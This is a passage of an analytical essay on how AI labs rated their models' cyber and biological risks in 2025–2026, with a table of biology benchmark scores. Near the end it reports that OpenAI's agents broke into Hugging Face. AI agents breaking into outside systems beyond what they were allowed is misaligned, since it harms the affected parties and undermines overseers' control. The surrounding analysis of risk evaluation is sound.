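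The biological rating has also stayed provisional for much longer. In September 2026, fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called it a precaution that laboratory studies might overturn. The cyber rating went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding of High in five months. We would expect this if hacking is easier to test, which suggests that ease of testing was a real reason for treating cyber less cautiously and not just a convenient one.

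Google came closest to treating cyber and biology equally. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold in both, though Google at first said it could not rule out the critical level only for biology. In November, Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold in cyber but not in biology. Google had by then revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, so the lower biology result does not mean its models had become worse at biology. It kept safeguards in place for both.

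Anthropic gave two reasons for activating ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 required it. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice running them. Neither reason is specific to biology. Anthropic could have built cyber classifiers in 2025 on the same grounds, but the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 came thirteen months after the biological ones.

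### The reversal in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic made its strictest release decision to that point, keeping Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its cyber abilities. It said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

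Five days before it published that card, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to take measures its policy did not require, such as pausing development. It said this had always been true but that readers had found the earlier wording unclear. Anthropic changed how it handled cyber, but the July version of the policy still has no cyber threshold.

OpenAI's ratings of Astra show the reversal most clearly. OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. The table gives the better of the results from Astra and a version trained not to refuse.

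| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

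Astra's hacking ability had risen sharply, but it was no better than Sol at predicting whether virus shells would assemble, and only slightly better on coronaviruses. The gap between its cyber and biology ratings therefore reflects a real difference in how fast the two abilities were improving. Astra still made some progress in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave it the highest score it had recorded on a virology test, and found that the model could design plausible proteins within limits of time and computing power under which earlier models had failed.

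OpenAI's evidence for the cyber rating is much more direct than its evidence for the biology rating. Astra broke into a real browser, whereas its biology tests had it predict laboratory measurements that stand in for dangerous work. OpenAI calls the pass marks for the four biology tests preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. An expert might also get dangerous help from a model that fails all four. OpenAI nevertheless took Astra's clear failure on these tests as enough to conclude that it did not need to be treated as Critical in biology. In 2025, doubts about the tests had been a reason for caution.

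### More caution or stronger evidence

Stronger evidence explains most of the change. Opus 4 had solved little more than half of its Cybench tasks, even with repeated attempts. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview solved all of its tasks every time. OpenAI's written definition of Critical in cyber was the same in September 2026 as in April 2025, so Astra's Critical rating was not the result of a looser definition.

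But OpenAI also became more cautious about cyber, and began taking precautions against capabilities it could not rule out, as it had for biology. It applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model needed them. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI compared its response to the steps it had taken for biology in June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle".

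OpenAI firmly rated GPT-5.6 Luna as High, although the model's test results did not clearly justify that rating. This also suggests that OpenAI's judgement had changed along with the evidence.

Events outside the tests may have contributed to that change. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in led OpenAI to tighten its controls on training and testing before it had concluded anything about Astra. No similar biological incident had prompted the 2025 safeguards.
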